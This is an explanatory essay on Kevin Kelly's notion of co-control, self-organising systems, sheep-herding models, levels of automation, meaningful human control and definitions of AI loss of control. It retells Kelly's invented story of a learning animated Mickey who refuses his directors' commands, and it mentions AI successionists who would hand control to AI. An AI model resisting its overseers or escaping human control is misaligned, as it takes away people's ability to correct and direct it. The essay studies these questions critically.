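# Co-control: guiding self-organising technology instead of commanding it

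## What is co-control, and what is self-organising technology?

Co-control is a relationship in which a person and a system with its own behaviour both shape what happens, and neither fully determines it. The word comes from Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, who settled on it in chapter 16 of *Out of Control* (1994), a book about beehives, ecosystems, robots and computer networks. Kelly expected engineers to build more and more machines modelled on living things, with many parts that respond to one another without a central plan. He thought people would influence these machines but no longer dictate what they did, and he could find no ordinary word for this relationship.

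The ideas behind the word are older. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics (the study of regulation in animals and machines), coined the term "self-organizing system" in 1947. Scientists have since applied it to ant colonies, lasers, cities and traffic lights. The complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson surveys this history in *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024).

The basic terms are easiest to understand through the example of a flock of sheep with a shepherd and a dog. Kelly also uses this example, and researchers have filmed, tracked and simulated herding.

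### How a flock holds together

Each sheep acts on what it can sense nearby. It keeps some distance from its neighbours, moves back towards them when they get too far away, and runs from a dog. Nobody tells it where to stand. This is all that autonomy means here. In the second chapter of *Out of Control*, Kelly calls the members of a swarm autonomous when each "reacts individually according to internal rules and the state of its local environment". By that definition, a sheep is autonomous, and so is a dot on a screen that follows a few lines of code.

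The computer animator Craig Reynolds wrote such lines in 1987. His dots, which he called boids, steer away from neighbours that come too close, match the average heading of those around them, and move towards their average position. For a herding game in virtual reality, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, took over these rules and added one for the dog. Each animal *i* updates its velocity *v* at every step:

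$$v_i(t+1) = v_i(t) + w_s S_i + w_a A_i + w_c C_i + w_r R_i$$

*S*, *A* and *C* stand for separation, alignment and cohesion, and the *w*'s are weights. *R* is a push directly away from the dog. It grows as the dog comes nearer and is zero beyond a fixed radius. No term refers to the flock as a whole, or to the pen where the player wants it. A flock still forms through self-organisation, which is order that arises from local interactions among parts, with no part or outsider arranging the whole.

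Gershenson offers a working notion in place of a definition. A system is self-organising when its elements interact to produce a global function or behaviour. This excludes centralised systems, where one or a few elements direct the rest, and jobs that people divide up so that each can do a share without needing to interact.

Whether a flock has become more organised depends on what is measured. When a motionless flock scattered over a field gathers, the animals' positions become easier to predict, but their velocities, which were all zero, become harder to predict. Entropy, the usual statistical measure of disorder, therefore falls for positions and rises for velocities. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen use a swarm of this kind to argue that self-organisation is a way of looking at systems rather than a special class of them. An observer has to choose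 which state counts as organised. A shepherd taking the flock to a pen would call a tight flock organised, but one who wants the whole pasture grazed evenly would not.

### Feedback loops and attractors

A feedback loop senses a system's output and uses it to change the system's next action. The dog and the flock form one. Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, found a short set of rules that lets a single simulated dog bring a large flock to a target. At each step the dog checks how spread out the sheep are. If they are all within a certain distance of the flock's centre, the dog heads for a point behind the flock, opposite the target, and drives the flock forward. If any have strayed further, it heads for a point behind the furthest one and pushes that sheep back to the flock. The dog stops when it gets very close to any sheep.

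Every move by the dog changes the shape of the flock, which determines the dog's next move. Real sheepdogs weave from side to side behind their sheep. Earlier modellers had to program the weaving in, but in this model it resulted from the dog switching between its two jobs. Recordings of a farm dog with 46 sheep wearing satellite trackers showed much the same pattern, though they covered only three runs with one experienced dog.

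An attractor is a state or pattern toward which a system tends from many starting points, as a marble in a bowl tends to the bottom. For a flock, a good candidate is the state in which every animal has its back to the dog. In *Controlling noisy herds*, Chakrabortty and Bhamla (2024) studied this in the small groups used at sheepdog trials. They built a model that tracks only which way each of five sheep is facing. A sheep facing the dog panics and turns at random, one standing side-on turns its back, and one already facing away does not respond. The sheep also copy each other, and occasionally one turns for no reason.

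Under these rules, the group tends to end up facing away from the dog, whatever the starting arrangement. Once all five sheep face away, the dog no longer affects their direction and they have no other direction to copy, so only a random turn can break the formation. "Light" sheep, the handlers' term for animals that respond to slight pressure, get there fast and mostly stay. "Heavy" sheep drift in and out of the formation, and often line up sideways to the dog. More pressure does not stop sheep from leaving it. As Chakrabortty put it in Georgia Tech's *Sheepdogs Reveal a Better Way to Guide Robot Swarms*, "dogs can steer the direction, but they can't hold that decision indefinitely".

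### Commanding, constraining and guiding

To command a system is to tell it what to do, action by action, and have it obey. A shepherd commands a dog with calls such as "come-bye" (circle the flock clockwise), "walk-up" (go straight towards it) and "that'll do" (stop work). Commands can be fine or coarse. In one version of a game that Yadav and colleagues built, players steered the dog with a joystick, and in the other they pressed a button for "flank", "drive" or "stop" and the dog worked out its own path. The 24 players penned an average of 10 of the 25 animals in ninety seconds with the joystick and 20 with the buttons. Ten players still preferred the joystick, one of them because it gave control of the dog at all times, so people evidently value command for something besides its results.

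A constraint limits what a system may do but leaves open what it does within that limit. One example is the virtual fence, which some farmers now use to contain sheep. A device on each animal gives a warning sound when the animal crosses an invisible line and an electric pulse if it keeps going. Inside the line, the sheep graze where they please. Constraints can fail. *Automated Virtual Fencing Can Effectively Contain Sheep*, a report on field trials, describes a night when a flock ran through the boundary and stayed on the wrong side until morning, mostly in one corner and presumably lying down. The researchers could not tell whether the sheep did not know how to get back or liked the spot.

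Guidance is influencing where a system ends up without specifying each of its actions, as the dog does with the flock. In the equation above, the dog's influence enters only through the term *R*, and only for animals within its radius. Those further away move because their neighbours move, so the flock's own rules spread the dog's effect. Kelly describes the method in *Out of Control* as applying force where it counts and turning a system's natural tendencies to new ends, as when a shepherd uses sheep's fear of wolves and a dog's liking for chasing sheep to gather the flock. Timing matters as much as force. According to Scientific American's *What AI-herding scientists can learn from watching 'sheepdog YouTube'*, a good dog waits until the animals happen to face the right way, moves them at once, and pauses when the formation breaks up. Researchers who try to do this deliberately with robots,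 chemicals or crowds call it guided self-organisation, which means steering a self-organising process toward a wanted outcome while leaving its local interactions to run.

### Why build technology that nobody fully commands?

Kelly compares most machines to a clock, which works through a long chain of steps in which each cause has one effect. His other extreme is the swarm, in which thousands of connected members act at once with no chain of command. He counts parallel computers, neural-network chips and the Internet as early swarm technology, and adds that real systems always mix the two.

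Kelly gives the swarm's advantages and drawbacks about equal space. A swarm can adapt to situations nobody foresaw, keep working when parts of it die, and produce novelty. It is also wasteful, slow to get going, and hard to predict or understand, and nobody is in charge of it. In *Out of Control*, he suggests using "clockware" where a job needs supreme control and "swarmware" where it needs supreme adaptability. He guessed that builders of autonomous robots would give up some adaptability to keep the robots from going off on their own. Gershenson argues more narrowly that self-organisation is useful in engineering when the problem itself keeps changing, because the designer can regulate how the parts interact instead of specifying the problem in advance.

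So people give up command in exchange for adaptability. Kelly also writes in his second chapter that people are responsible for a self-organising system whether or not they understand it.

### The obstinate mouse

The sixteenth chapter of *Out of Control*, "The Future of Control", opens with a story set in what was then the near future. Three young graphic artists at Disney take apart the old cartoons and rebuild Mickey Mouse as a software character who can walk, leap and show surprise without an animator. For one scene, his only instruction is to enter a room and chase his hat. Simulated physics produces his stumble on the stairs, the bounce and the rumpled carpet. At this stage Mickey is convenient and entirely obedient to his script.

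Then the artists add a module that lets him learn. Gestures from the takes that the director keeps become stronger in the next take, and the programmers go on adjusting his code from outside. Over five years he becomes a fine comic actor, but directors hate working with him and put up with it because he is Mickey Mouse. He turns hostile to Donald Duck. When a mallet hits him on the head, he flies into a rage and will not cooperate. He balks when told to walk off a cliff because he has learned to avoid edges. "It's like an ecology," the programmers say, because they cannot remove his bad habits without upsetting the good ones.

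Mickey moved on his own from the first day and still followed the script; the trouble began when he started learning. His refusal at the cliff comes from a trait that anybody would want in a character who has to find his way round a set. The story is invented, so it is not evidence that a real system would behave the same way. It does illustrate Kelly's idea of a creation whose useful and unwelcome behaviour come from the same source, so that its makers have to work around the unwelcome behaviour to keep the useful behaviour.

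Kelly's main claim, which he draws from this, is that control is a spectrum. At one end is the control Walt Disney had over the hand-drawn mouse of *Steamboat Willie*, when, as Kelly puts it, the two were one. At the other end is "out of control", a phrase he admits greatly exaggerates where lively machines will end up. The kinds of control in between have no names, but parents and pet owners know them well. They have some direct authority, as far as the child or dog obeys, and a larger indirect influence through upbringing and training.

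Kelly then considers several words for this kind of control. "Shepherding" is good because a shepherd has partial authority over a flock. "Husbanding", as a farmer husbands plants, conveys the idea of helping things towards their natural goals or deflecting them slightly for one's own. "Managing" comes closest, and he gives the examples of managing a difficult child, a barking dog and a sales department of 300. But it still suggests too much oversight. People say that they manage the Everglades, though they have little say in what the snakes and marsh grass do there.

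He ends with the word "co-control", which he introduces with the example of airliners that a pilot and a computer fly together. In the chapter, he also uses "partnership" and "cyborgian control" to mean nearly the same thing.

### What the word commits him to

In co-control, human influence is indirect. Kelly writes that lively machines "will remain indirectly under our influence and guidance but free of our domination". This claims both that humans will keep some influence and that they will not dominate, but he argues only for the second. Children and pets show that partial control is common, but not that it lasts whatever the creation becomes, since an adult can generally outwit a toddler or a dog.

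The creation also pushes back, as sheep do against a herding dog. Early, Aalders and colleagues (2020) coded 48 videos of dogs at an Australian trial for *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions*. They found that a single sheep broke away from the flock more than three times a minute on average, and that when a sheep stamped its foot, the dog tended to stop moving. In *Out of Control*, Kelly also imagines a friendlier kind of pushing. An actor's face and gestures drive an animated cat, while the cat's software adjusts the performance to make it more catlike.

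He expects the two sides to be in "a constant tussle", as he thinks all autonomous things are, so the machine would never settle into obedience. But a skilled partnership may show little of this struggle, since the dogs with higher scores in the Australian videos had fewer escapes to deal with.

The last and largest commitment is that "the creator must share control, and his destiny, with his creations". Sharing control follows from the earlier commitments, but Kelly gives no argument for sharing a destiny. The closest he comes is the end of the Mickey story, where Disney has to live with its most valuable actor's temper because it cannot drop him. On that reading, sharing a destiny with a system means depending on it too heavily to abandon it. Kelly also leaves it unclear whether "must" is a forecast or advice, and mostly writes as if it were both.

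### Second thoughts in 2026

Kelly has returned to the book several times. In the latest version of his retrospective, *Still Out of Control* (Kelly, 2026), he finds nothing to retract except typing errors, but calls the title his biggest regret. He writes that the book was never about losing control and was more about "a new kind of para-control", which he does not define, along with decentralised power and the good things that come out of complex systems. Neither the word nor the regret appears in the 2021 version, posted on The Technium as *Still Out of Control*, so the change of emphasis seems recent.

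Both versions call neural networks, the technology behind current AI, the prime example of the bottom-up, decentralised systems that the book described. They are also the one development in the field that surprised Kelly, because they worked much better than anyone had predicted. His claim that they are the prime example is less certain than he makes it sound. Gershenson leaves open whether it is useful to describe large language models as self-organising. His own criterion gives a reason to doubt it, because the "self" in the term means that no outside signal directs the elements. In standard training, an error measured against a target that the designers chose determines how each connection changes. But the trained network fits Kelly's thesis well, since nobody specified in detail what it does or how.

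Kelly also accepts that a completely decentralised system may not take people all the way to what they want, though he still thinks the bottom is usually the best place to start. In an earlier Technium essay, *The Bottom is Not Enough*, he argued that evolution without direction works but takes far too long. He added that even Wikipedia, the favourite example of a leaderless project, had an elite of editors at its centre, and that its co-founder Jimmy Wales banned persistent vandals on their advice. He compared editors to vitamins, which a body needs only in trace amounts. He therefore accepts some top-down control, contrary to what the title he regrets suggests.

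### Who sets the goal, and who wins?

Co-control is a loose notion. It means that two parties shape an outcome, but it leaves the terms between them unspecified, and two of these gaps are serious.

One open question is who chooses the goals. In Kelly's examples, someone sets the goal in advance: the studio wants a film, and the shepherd wants the sheep in the pen. They share control over the means but not over the goal. Yet a creator who shares a destiny with a creation might be expected to share the choice of goals too, and Kelly never says whether Mickey has any influence over the script. The question arises even if nobody raises it. According to Gershenson and Heylighen, the parts of an artificial self-organising system settle into a configuration of their own, and that configuration defines the system's purpose, which may not be the one the builder had in mind.

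Kelly's term also leaves open what happens when the parties disagree and only one can have its way. His aircraft example covers both a plane whose pilots can override the computer and one whose pilots cannot. In the Mickey example, the director wants Mickey to go over the cliff, Mickey stays on the safe side, and the story moves on. The shepherding example makes this gap easy to overlook, because a shepherd who fails to move the flock one afternoon can come back the next day with a second dog.

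## What positions lie between full command and loss of control?

Kelly thought that the kinds of control between Disney's hand-drawn mouse and "out of control" had no names. Several have names now, because engineers, lawyers and philosophers needed them for arguments about weapons and cars. The table lists seven positions, from the most human direction to the least, to add detail that the word "co-control" lacks. Its last column covers moral responsibility rather than legal liability, because liability varies by country.

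| Position | Who sets the goal | Who chooses each action | Who can stop it | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command of every action | The person | The person | The person | The person |
| Supervision with a veto | The person | The machine, subject to the veto | The supervisor, if there is time | The supervisor, fairly or not |
| Meaningful human control | The people whose reasons the system must follow | Often the machine | Depends on the design | At least one person who understood the system |
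| Shared or traded control | Usually the person | Both at once, or whoever has the turn | Whichever side can override the other | Often unclear |
| Constraints and goals only | Whoever sets the limits | The system, within the limits | Whoever set the limits, if they can still enforce them | Whoever set the limits, and any people working within them |
| Indirect shepherding | The shepherd, as far as the system's own tendencies allow | Each part of the system | Nobody at once | The shepherd |
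| Deliberate release | The system | The system | Nobody | The people who released it, if anyone |

### Command and veto

Surgical robots usually copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, and the surgeon can override them at any moment. This is command at its best, because the surgeon knows the situation, acts on it and remains responsible for the result. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, cites specialists who find it unsurprising that the ethics of robot surgery is still at an early stage.

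The lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro want something close to this for weapons. They hold that a human operator must always decide to begin an attack shortly before it happens. But people also give commands they should not. Airliners have an interlock that keeps pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground, and few passengers would want the pilots to have more control.

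A supervisor with a veto leaves the work to the machine and steps in when something looks wrong. The best-known description of this arrangement comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports afterwards, less reliably at each level, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person.

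If a supervisor is away and doesn't respond, the work waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose matching the degree of human control to the risk. AI could handle routine tasks such as data entry on its own, people would supervise its proposals in riskier work such as content moderation, and people would make the final decision wherever lives are at stake. This would reserve people's limited attention for the decisions that matter most. But people can hold a veto without paying attention. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the democracy movement. The company's investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. According to press reports collected by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing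 AI Loss of Control*, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and someone later added the slogan without submitting it for approval.

### Meaningful human control

Because of cases like this, many people ask for more than a human "in the loop". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. Both supporters and critics of autonomous weapons could endorse the phrase, and Liu and Xu point out that it still has no universally accepted definition.

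The most influential attempt to define meaningful human control is by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons. From this they derive two conditions necessary for a machine to be under such control. The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition is that one can always trace the system's actions to at least one human in the chain of design and use.

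In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) use a thermometer to explain tracking and tracing. The mercury tracks temperature because it rises and falls with temperature and does not respond to humidity. Tracing fails if the person reading the thermometer does not know that mercury expands when heated. Similarly, someone who does not know the traffic rules cannot properly supervise an automated car, however closely they watch it.

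Neither condition requires someone to be operating the controls at the critical moment. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, illustrate this with a drunk driver, who may be unable to avoid a crash but is still to blame because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. An engineer who released a badly tested system would be in much the same position. Conversely, an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present and causes what follows, but does not have meaningful control.

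The best argument for this position is that it lets a machine act faster than any supervisor could follow, while somebody still answers for it. It doesn't settle whose reasons count. A car's passenger, its manufacturer and a cyclist in the next lane may all have good reasons that conflict. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do propose that a person's share of responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They imagine a car that can complete whole trips by itself, as its maker advertises, but whose driver must stay alert and take over on request. By their rule, it would be unfair to put all the blame on a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour.

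Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine will perform. Governments have been inconsistent about the human role they require. In its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoided the word "control", which American officials thought could imply constant human input. In 2018 the same government's Department of Transportation issued guidance on automated vehicles that no longer assumed a human driver.

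### Sharing and trading the controls

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they take turns at the whole task. Flemisch and colleagues use a horse and rider as their model for both. The bit and reins carry signals in both directions, so the horse and rider can negotiate direction and speed. According to them, the standard levels of driving automation descend from a scale that engineers based on this comparison. They also point to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every driver to be able at all times "to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". The words about guiding animals allowed lawyers to argue that a driver need not steer directly.

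The best argument for sharing control is that each side makes up for what the other misses, but experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice. Sharing control also requires a rule for settling disagreements. The horse and rider are a less reassuring model here, because the horse is much stronger than the rider.

### Constraints, shepherding and release

A person can also set only the goal and the limits, and leave the choice of actions to the system. For weapons, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini call this boxed autonomy. A human confines the weapon to an operational box and lets it work inside. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then rules that base the kind of human control required on the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works, because they do not think one policy suits every weapon.

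Firms treat their employees in much the same way. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that sets its drivers' routes and pays a bonus for reaching a target, but does not tell them how to take a bend. This works well because drivers know things that their managers do not, but it works badly when the target is a poor measure of what the company wants. If the company counts a parcel as delivered once the driver has scanned it at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan it there and keep it. The driver then shares the blame with whoever designed the bonus, but if a machine replaced the driver, only the company would be responsible.

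Shepherding differs from this because the shepherd keeps working while the system moves. It is the position closest to Kelly's, and it best suits systems too large or too lively for anyone to specify, such as a flock or a marsh. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, go further than Kelly. They argue that an outsider can only disturb a social system, not command it, and they call the belief in control a collapsing fantasy. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means watching how a system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who does this well enough to get reliable results has control that is imperfect but still matters. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and Flemisch and colleagues offer a way to decide particular cases. They define control as influence strong enough to keep a situation in a region that the controller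 prefers. By that definition, a shepherd has control if the flock usually reaches the pen, and at most some influence if it goes where it likes.

The people at the far end would give up control on purpose. The most radical are the "AI successionists", who are willing to see AI take over humanity's place. The writer Daniel Faggella, one of them, opposes human suffering and destruction and argues for handing over only to a successor that deserves it. Anthony Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer, founded a religion called Way of the Future in 2015 to worship a godhead based on AI. The best case for letting go is probably that parents do it with their children, and most people would think worse of a parent who refused. But parents know roughly what a grown human being is like, and they release their children into a society that can restrain them if need be. Letting go also wouldn't end all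 responsibility. If a drunk driver is to blame for drinking, people who release a system are to blame for releasing it, even if they can't control it afterwards.

### Do these positions form a single line?

Kelly called control a spectrum, and the table is arranged as one, but its order is only approximate. SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Calvert reads level 0 as full human control, levels 1 and 2 as shared control, and level 3 as supervised autonomy. At levels 4 and 5 the car does all the driving. On this reading, shared control is closer to full human control than supervision is, which reverses the table's order. Both orders are reasonable, because someone who shares the wheel does more of the driving than a supervisor, who does none, but the car may overrule them whenever they disagree, whereas a supervisor has the last word. Meaningful human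 control is even harder to place on the spectrum, because it is a test that a system could pass or fail at several points along it.

Firlej and Taeihagh compare precision-guided munitions, which move and trigger by themselves but do not choose their targets, with Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun, which picks out targets with motion detectors but depends on people for movement and triggering. It makes little sense to ask which is more autonomous. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken his levels of automation more seriously than anyone expected.

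Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the single scale from human control to automation with a separate scale for each, because a single scale implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano involves high human control and low automation, which is what players want. A mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman usually aims for high levels of both, as with a surgical robot that lets the surgeon make finer incisions than an unaided hand could.

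He is right that automation can add to what a person controls. But when a pilot and the software push in opposite directions, more power for one means less for the other, even if their control is scored on two separate axes. Where both scores are high, the person and the machine generally control different things, as when a photographer chooses the picture and the camera sets the exposure. A description of control therefore has to specify what is being controlled.

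### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control rarely define what people stand to lose. They define being in control as setting goals that one can plausibly attain but that would not come about anyway, and reaching them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Someone who hopes to win a fair lottery is not in control either, because the goal is possible but they have no reliable way to reach it. Having power over things is not enough, since a farmer with a fine harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry.

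Whoever sets the goal is an "entity", which may be a person, a company or a looser group such as the world's mathematicians. Whatever the entity uses to reach the goal is a "system". For a goal *g* and a system *s*, the authors write

$$f(g,s) \in \{\text{yes},\text{no}\}$$

where the answer is yes if *g* is plausible and *s* can reliably bring it about. An entity is in control of *g* if it has at least one system available for which the answer is yes. It can therefore control *g* without controlling another goal *h*, even when *h* is a step on the way to *g*.

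Control in this sense has four aspects. The delivery company must be able to set and change its goals, for instance by switching a load to rail when snow closes the road. It needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. This loop can fail at any stage. A driver may have the sun in his eyes, see an obstacle but be too drunk to react, or brake in time but find that the brakes do not work. The company also needs requisite variety, Ashby's term for having enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A replacement truck makes up for one breakdown, but not for an earthquake that keeps most of the drivers at home. Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. Drivers can have goals of their own, such as learning the guitar in the evenings, as long as these do not harm the company, as driving off with the cargo would.

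The last two aspects often conflict. Rules that control what drivers do also limit how they can respond when something unexpected happens, so tight control over the parts can reduce control over the whole. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls a broader version of this the control paradox, and it is perhaps the best argument for Kelly's partial control. On this view, the shepherd loses nothing important by letting each sheep find its own footing.

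It also follows that the question "Are people in control?" is incomplete unless it specifies which people, and at what level. When the driver steals the cargo, the company loses control of its delivery, but the driver is still in control.

### A passenger who does not steer

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the control of a car into three levels: strategic (where to go and by what route), tactical (when to overtake or give way) and operational (steering and braking). Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, connect this division with meaningful human control. A woman who takes a driverless taxi to the airport gives up the two lower levels and most of the choice of route, but she still chooses the destination. The taxi gets her to the airport by ten (*g*), though no system in it lets her steer round a bend herself (*h*).

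Halfway there she learns that her flight is cancelled, and she changes the destination to the railway station. If the taxi turns round, she has kept control at the level she cares about. Now suppose the app accepts no changes once a trip has begun. The taxi still drives perfectly and reaches the airport on time, but she has lost the control that mattered to her, and being able to steer for part of the trip would not have made up for being unable to change the destination.

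A blind passenger cannot steer an ordinary car and can travel in one only if somebody drives her. A self-driving taxi takes no steering away from her and lets her choose where to go. She has more control than before, although a scale running from human control to automation would show this as a move towards automation.

Her control at the top depends on what happens lower down. A burst tyre may delay her by ten minutes, while a crash could prevent her from achieving any of her goals. Her control also gives none to people outside the car. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Herzberg had no part in setting the car's destination and no means of stopping it.

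### Loss of control as a failure to constrain AI

Most writing on AI defines loss of control more narrowly. Chin and colleagues quote a 2025 definition by Somani and co-authors, in which control is lost when "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and serious unintended consequences may follow. They also cite a 2026 report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which similarly describes AI systems that operate outside human control. Both definitions concern people's power over a machine, whereas Chin and colleagues are concerned with what people can still do for themselves.

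A definition of loss of control based on constraint leaves out harm from AI systems that are properly restrained. Anyone can now easily produce fake evidence with AI, and courts have to work much harder to check it. If there are too many fakes, courts will no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, even though every AI involved did exactly what its user asked. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people can lose control this way without any AI gaining it. The narrower definition also doesn't specify who constrains the AI. A government might keep its AI under perfect control and use it to take control away from everyone else.

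The broader definition also has weaknesses. It covers so much that missing a train counts as a loss of control, which the authors readily accept. They deal with this by asking whether a loss is recoverable, but that relies heavily on a distinction that is not in the definition. A more serious problem is that people can adjust their goals to what they can get. The authors let whoever sets a goal judge what is plausible, and they say that control implies nothing about whether goals are good. A prisoner who has learned to want only what the guards allow could set such goals and reach them reliably. The authors can reply that the prisoner's small goals no longer serve larger ones, such as being free, but this reply fails if the larger goals have shrunk as well.

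The two definitions also disagree about a system that nobody can stop but that has so far done what people wanted. Suppose the taxi has no emergency stop and no operator can reach it, but it has always accepted a new destination. On the narrower definition, the passenger's position was already precarious when the doors closed, though it might not yet count as a loss of control without serious consequences. For Chin and colleagues, she is in control as long as the taxi is reliable, and the evidence that it is reliable comes from trips on which nothing would have made it refuse her.

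## By what means can a self-organising system be steered?

Designers can steer a self-organising system by limiting how its parts behave and interact, without trying to control exactly how it reaches the outcome they want. This is the field's usual way of resolving the apparent contradiction in "guided self-organisation", since guiding a system means having some control over it, while a self-organising system organises itself. The announcement of a conference in Edinburgh, *Guided Self-Organisation 2020*, describes the problem in similar terms and gives the same answer, based on the difference between control and constraint.

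Passengers on the Mexico City metro, for example, used to push their way into trains before others could get out. In December 2016, Gershenson and his colleagues put up signs at one station showing roughly where the doors would open, with a request to keep that space clear (*Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gershenson 2020). Passengers began to queue, which the researchers had neither suggested nor expected, and some queues ran up the stairs. Several other busy stations now have the signs. The signs steered the crowd "toward a desired configuration", in the words of Gershenson's definition of guided self-organisation, without changing the people in it.

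The distinction between control and constraint is useful but not sharp. A tight enough constraint amounts to a command; a person in a narrow corridor, for example, can only walk along it. A loose constraint may not steer anything. A fence keeps sheep off the road, but it gets them into the pen only if they wander in by themselves once every other way is closed. Designers therefore depend on tendencies the system already has. Prokopenko, Polani and Ay (2014), in *On the cross-disciplinary nature of guided self-organisation*, warn that self-organisation is hard to engineer on demand and "resists crude interventions".

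### Four ways to move a system between attractors

Those tendencies are easiest to describe as attractors. According to *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013), a system does not always settle by itself into the configuration people want. When it doesn't, they have to change its attractors or move it from one to another. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) describes guided self-organisation as finding or designing dynamics that lead to particular attractors.

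We can picture a self-organising system as a marble in a landscape with several hollows. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) reviews how people control large groups of simple robots and sorts the methods into four channels, each of which affects the marble or the landscape differently.

An operator can switch the rules that all the robots follow, for instance from spreading out to gathering. This replaces the whole set of states the group can settle into, and it takes only one short message. Somebody must first write and test a library of behaviours, and the robots must be reliable enough to work without supervision between commands. The operator also has to recognise each behaviour when it is half finished and choose the right moment to switch, since waiting sometimes gives a better result than switching at once.

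Changing a parameter keeps a system's rules but alters which patterns it tends to settle into. In a well-known model of animal groups by Iain Couzin and colleagues, the animals follow much the same three rules as Reynolds's boids, but each rule applies in its own zone of distance. Changing the sizes of these zones can turn a loose swarm into a rotating ring or a group that travels in parallel. A single number may reorganise thousands of animals, but its effect is indirect, and the same setting can lead to different patterns depending on how the animals start out. Kolling and colleagues found that designers mostly fixed parameters in advance, and that hardly anyone had tested whether operators could steer a swarm by adjusting them while it ran.

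Someone can also alter the environment. The robots keep their rules but respond to a beacon, a wall or a "virtual pheromone", a digital mark that fades like an ant's scent trail. In the landscape, this digs a new hollow in one place. The method suits large groups, and in one simulation operators used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots. But a beacon affects only robots that come near it, and it keeps affecting them until someone removes it. In a foraging task, untrained operators did worse when they placed beacons than when they selected from the same seven behaviours. Physicists use walls in a similar way. *Steering self-organisation through confinement* (2022) calls confinement a "control knob" for collective behaviour, but adds that steering requires feedback so that the walls or the units can adapt as the pattern develops.

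The remaining channel is to act through selected members. An operator drives one or a few robots, and the others respond to them under their usual rules, as cockroaches once followed robots that biologists had placed among them. This can push the marble over a ridge without changing the landscape. Kolling and colleagues also count repelling "predators" as leaders, so a sheepdog would count. Leading gives finer control than the other channels, but it depends on the leader's influence spreading, and continuous steering takes training, attention and a fast connection. In one set of experiments, operators had better control when the robots could tell which of their neighbours was the leader. When the robots' sensors were unreliable, several leaders that looked like everyone else worked better.

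### Why not specify everything?

All four channels leave most of the detail to the system. Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety gives a reason for this. Variety is the number of different states that something can be in. If a regulator has 3 possible responses to 12 possible disturbances, and each response taken alone turns different disturbances into different outcomes, it cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4.

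The proof takes only a few lines. If the regulator always gave the same response, the 12 disturbances would lead to 12 outcomes. With 3 responses, it can make some disturbances end in the same outcome by answering them differently. But a given response leads to a given outcome from only one disturbance, so at most 3 disturbances can share an outcome. Twelve disturbances therefore need at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. In general,

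$$\text{outcomes} \ge \frac{\text{disturbances}}{\text{responses}}$$

A regulator that must produce the same outcome every time needs 12 responses. Gershenson has this case in mind when he writes that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls. His example is a factory robot that handles seven types of box and must distinguish all seven and treat each correctly. If people can accept four different outcomes, the regulator needs only three responses, so tolerance reduces the control required.

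The law's condition also matters. A roof is a single response that keeps the floor dry in rain, hail and sleet, so the law sets no lower limit for it. Engineers call this passive control or buffering, and it is usually cheaper where it is available.

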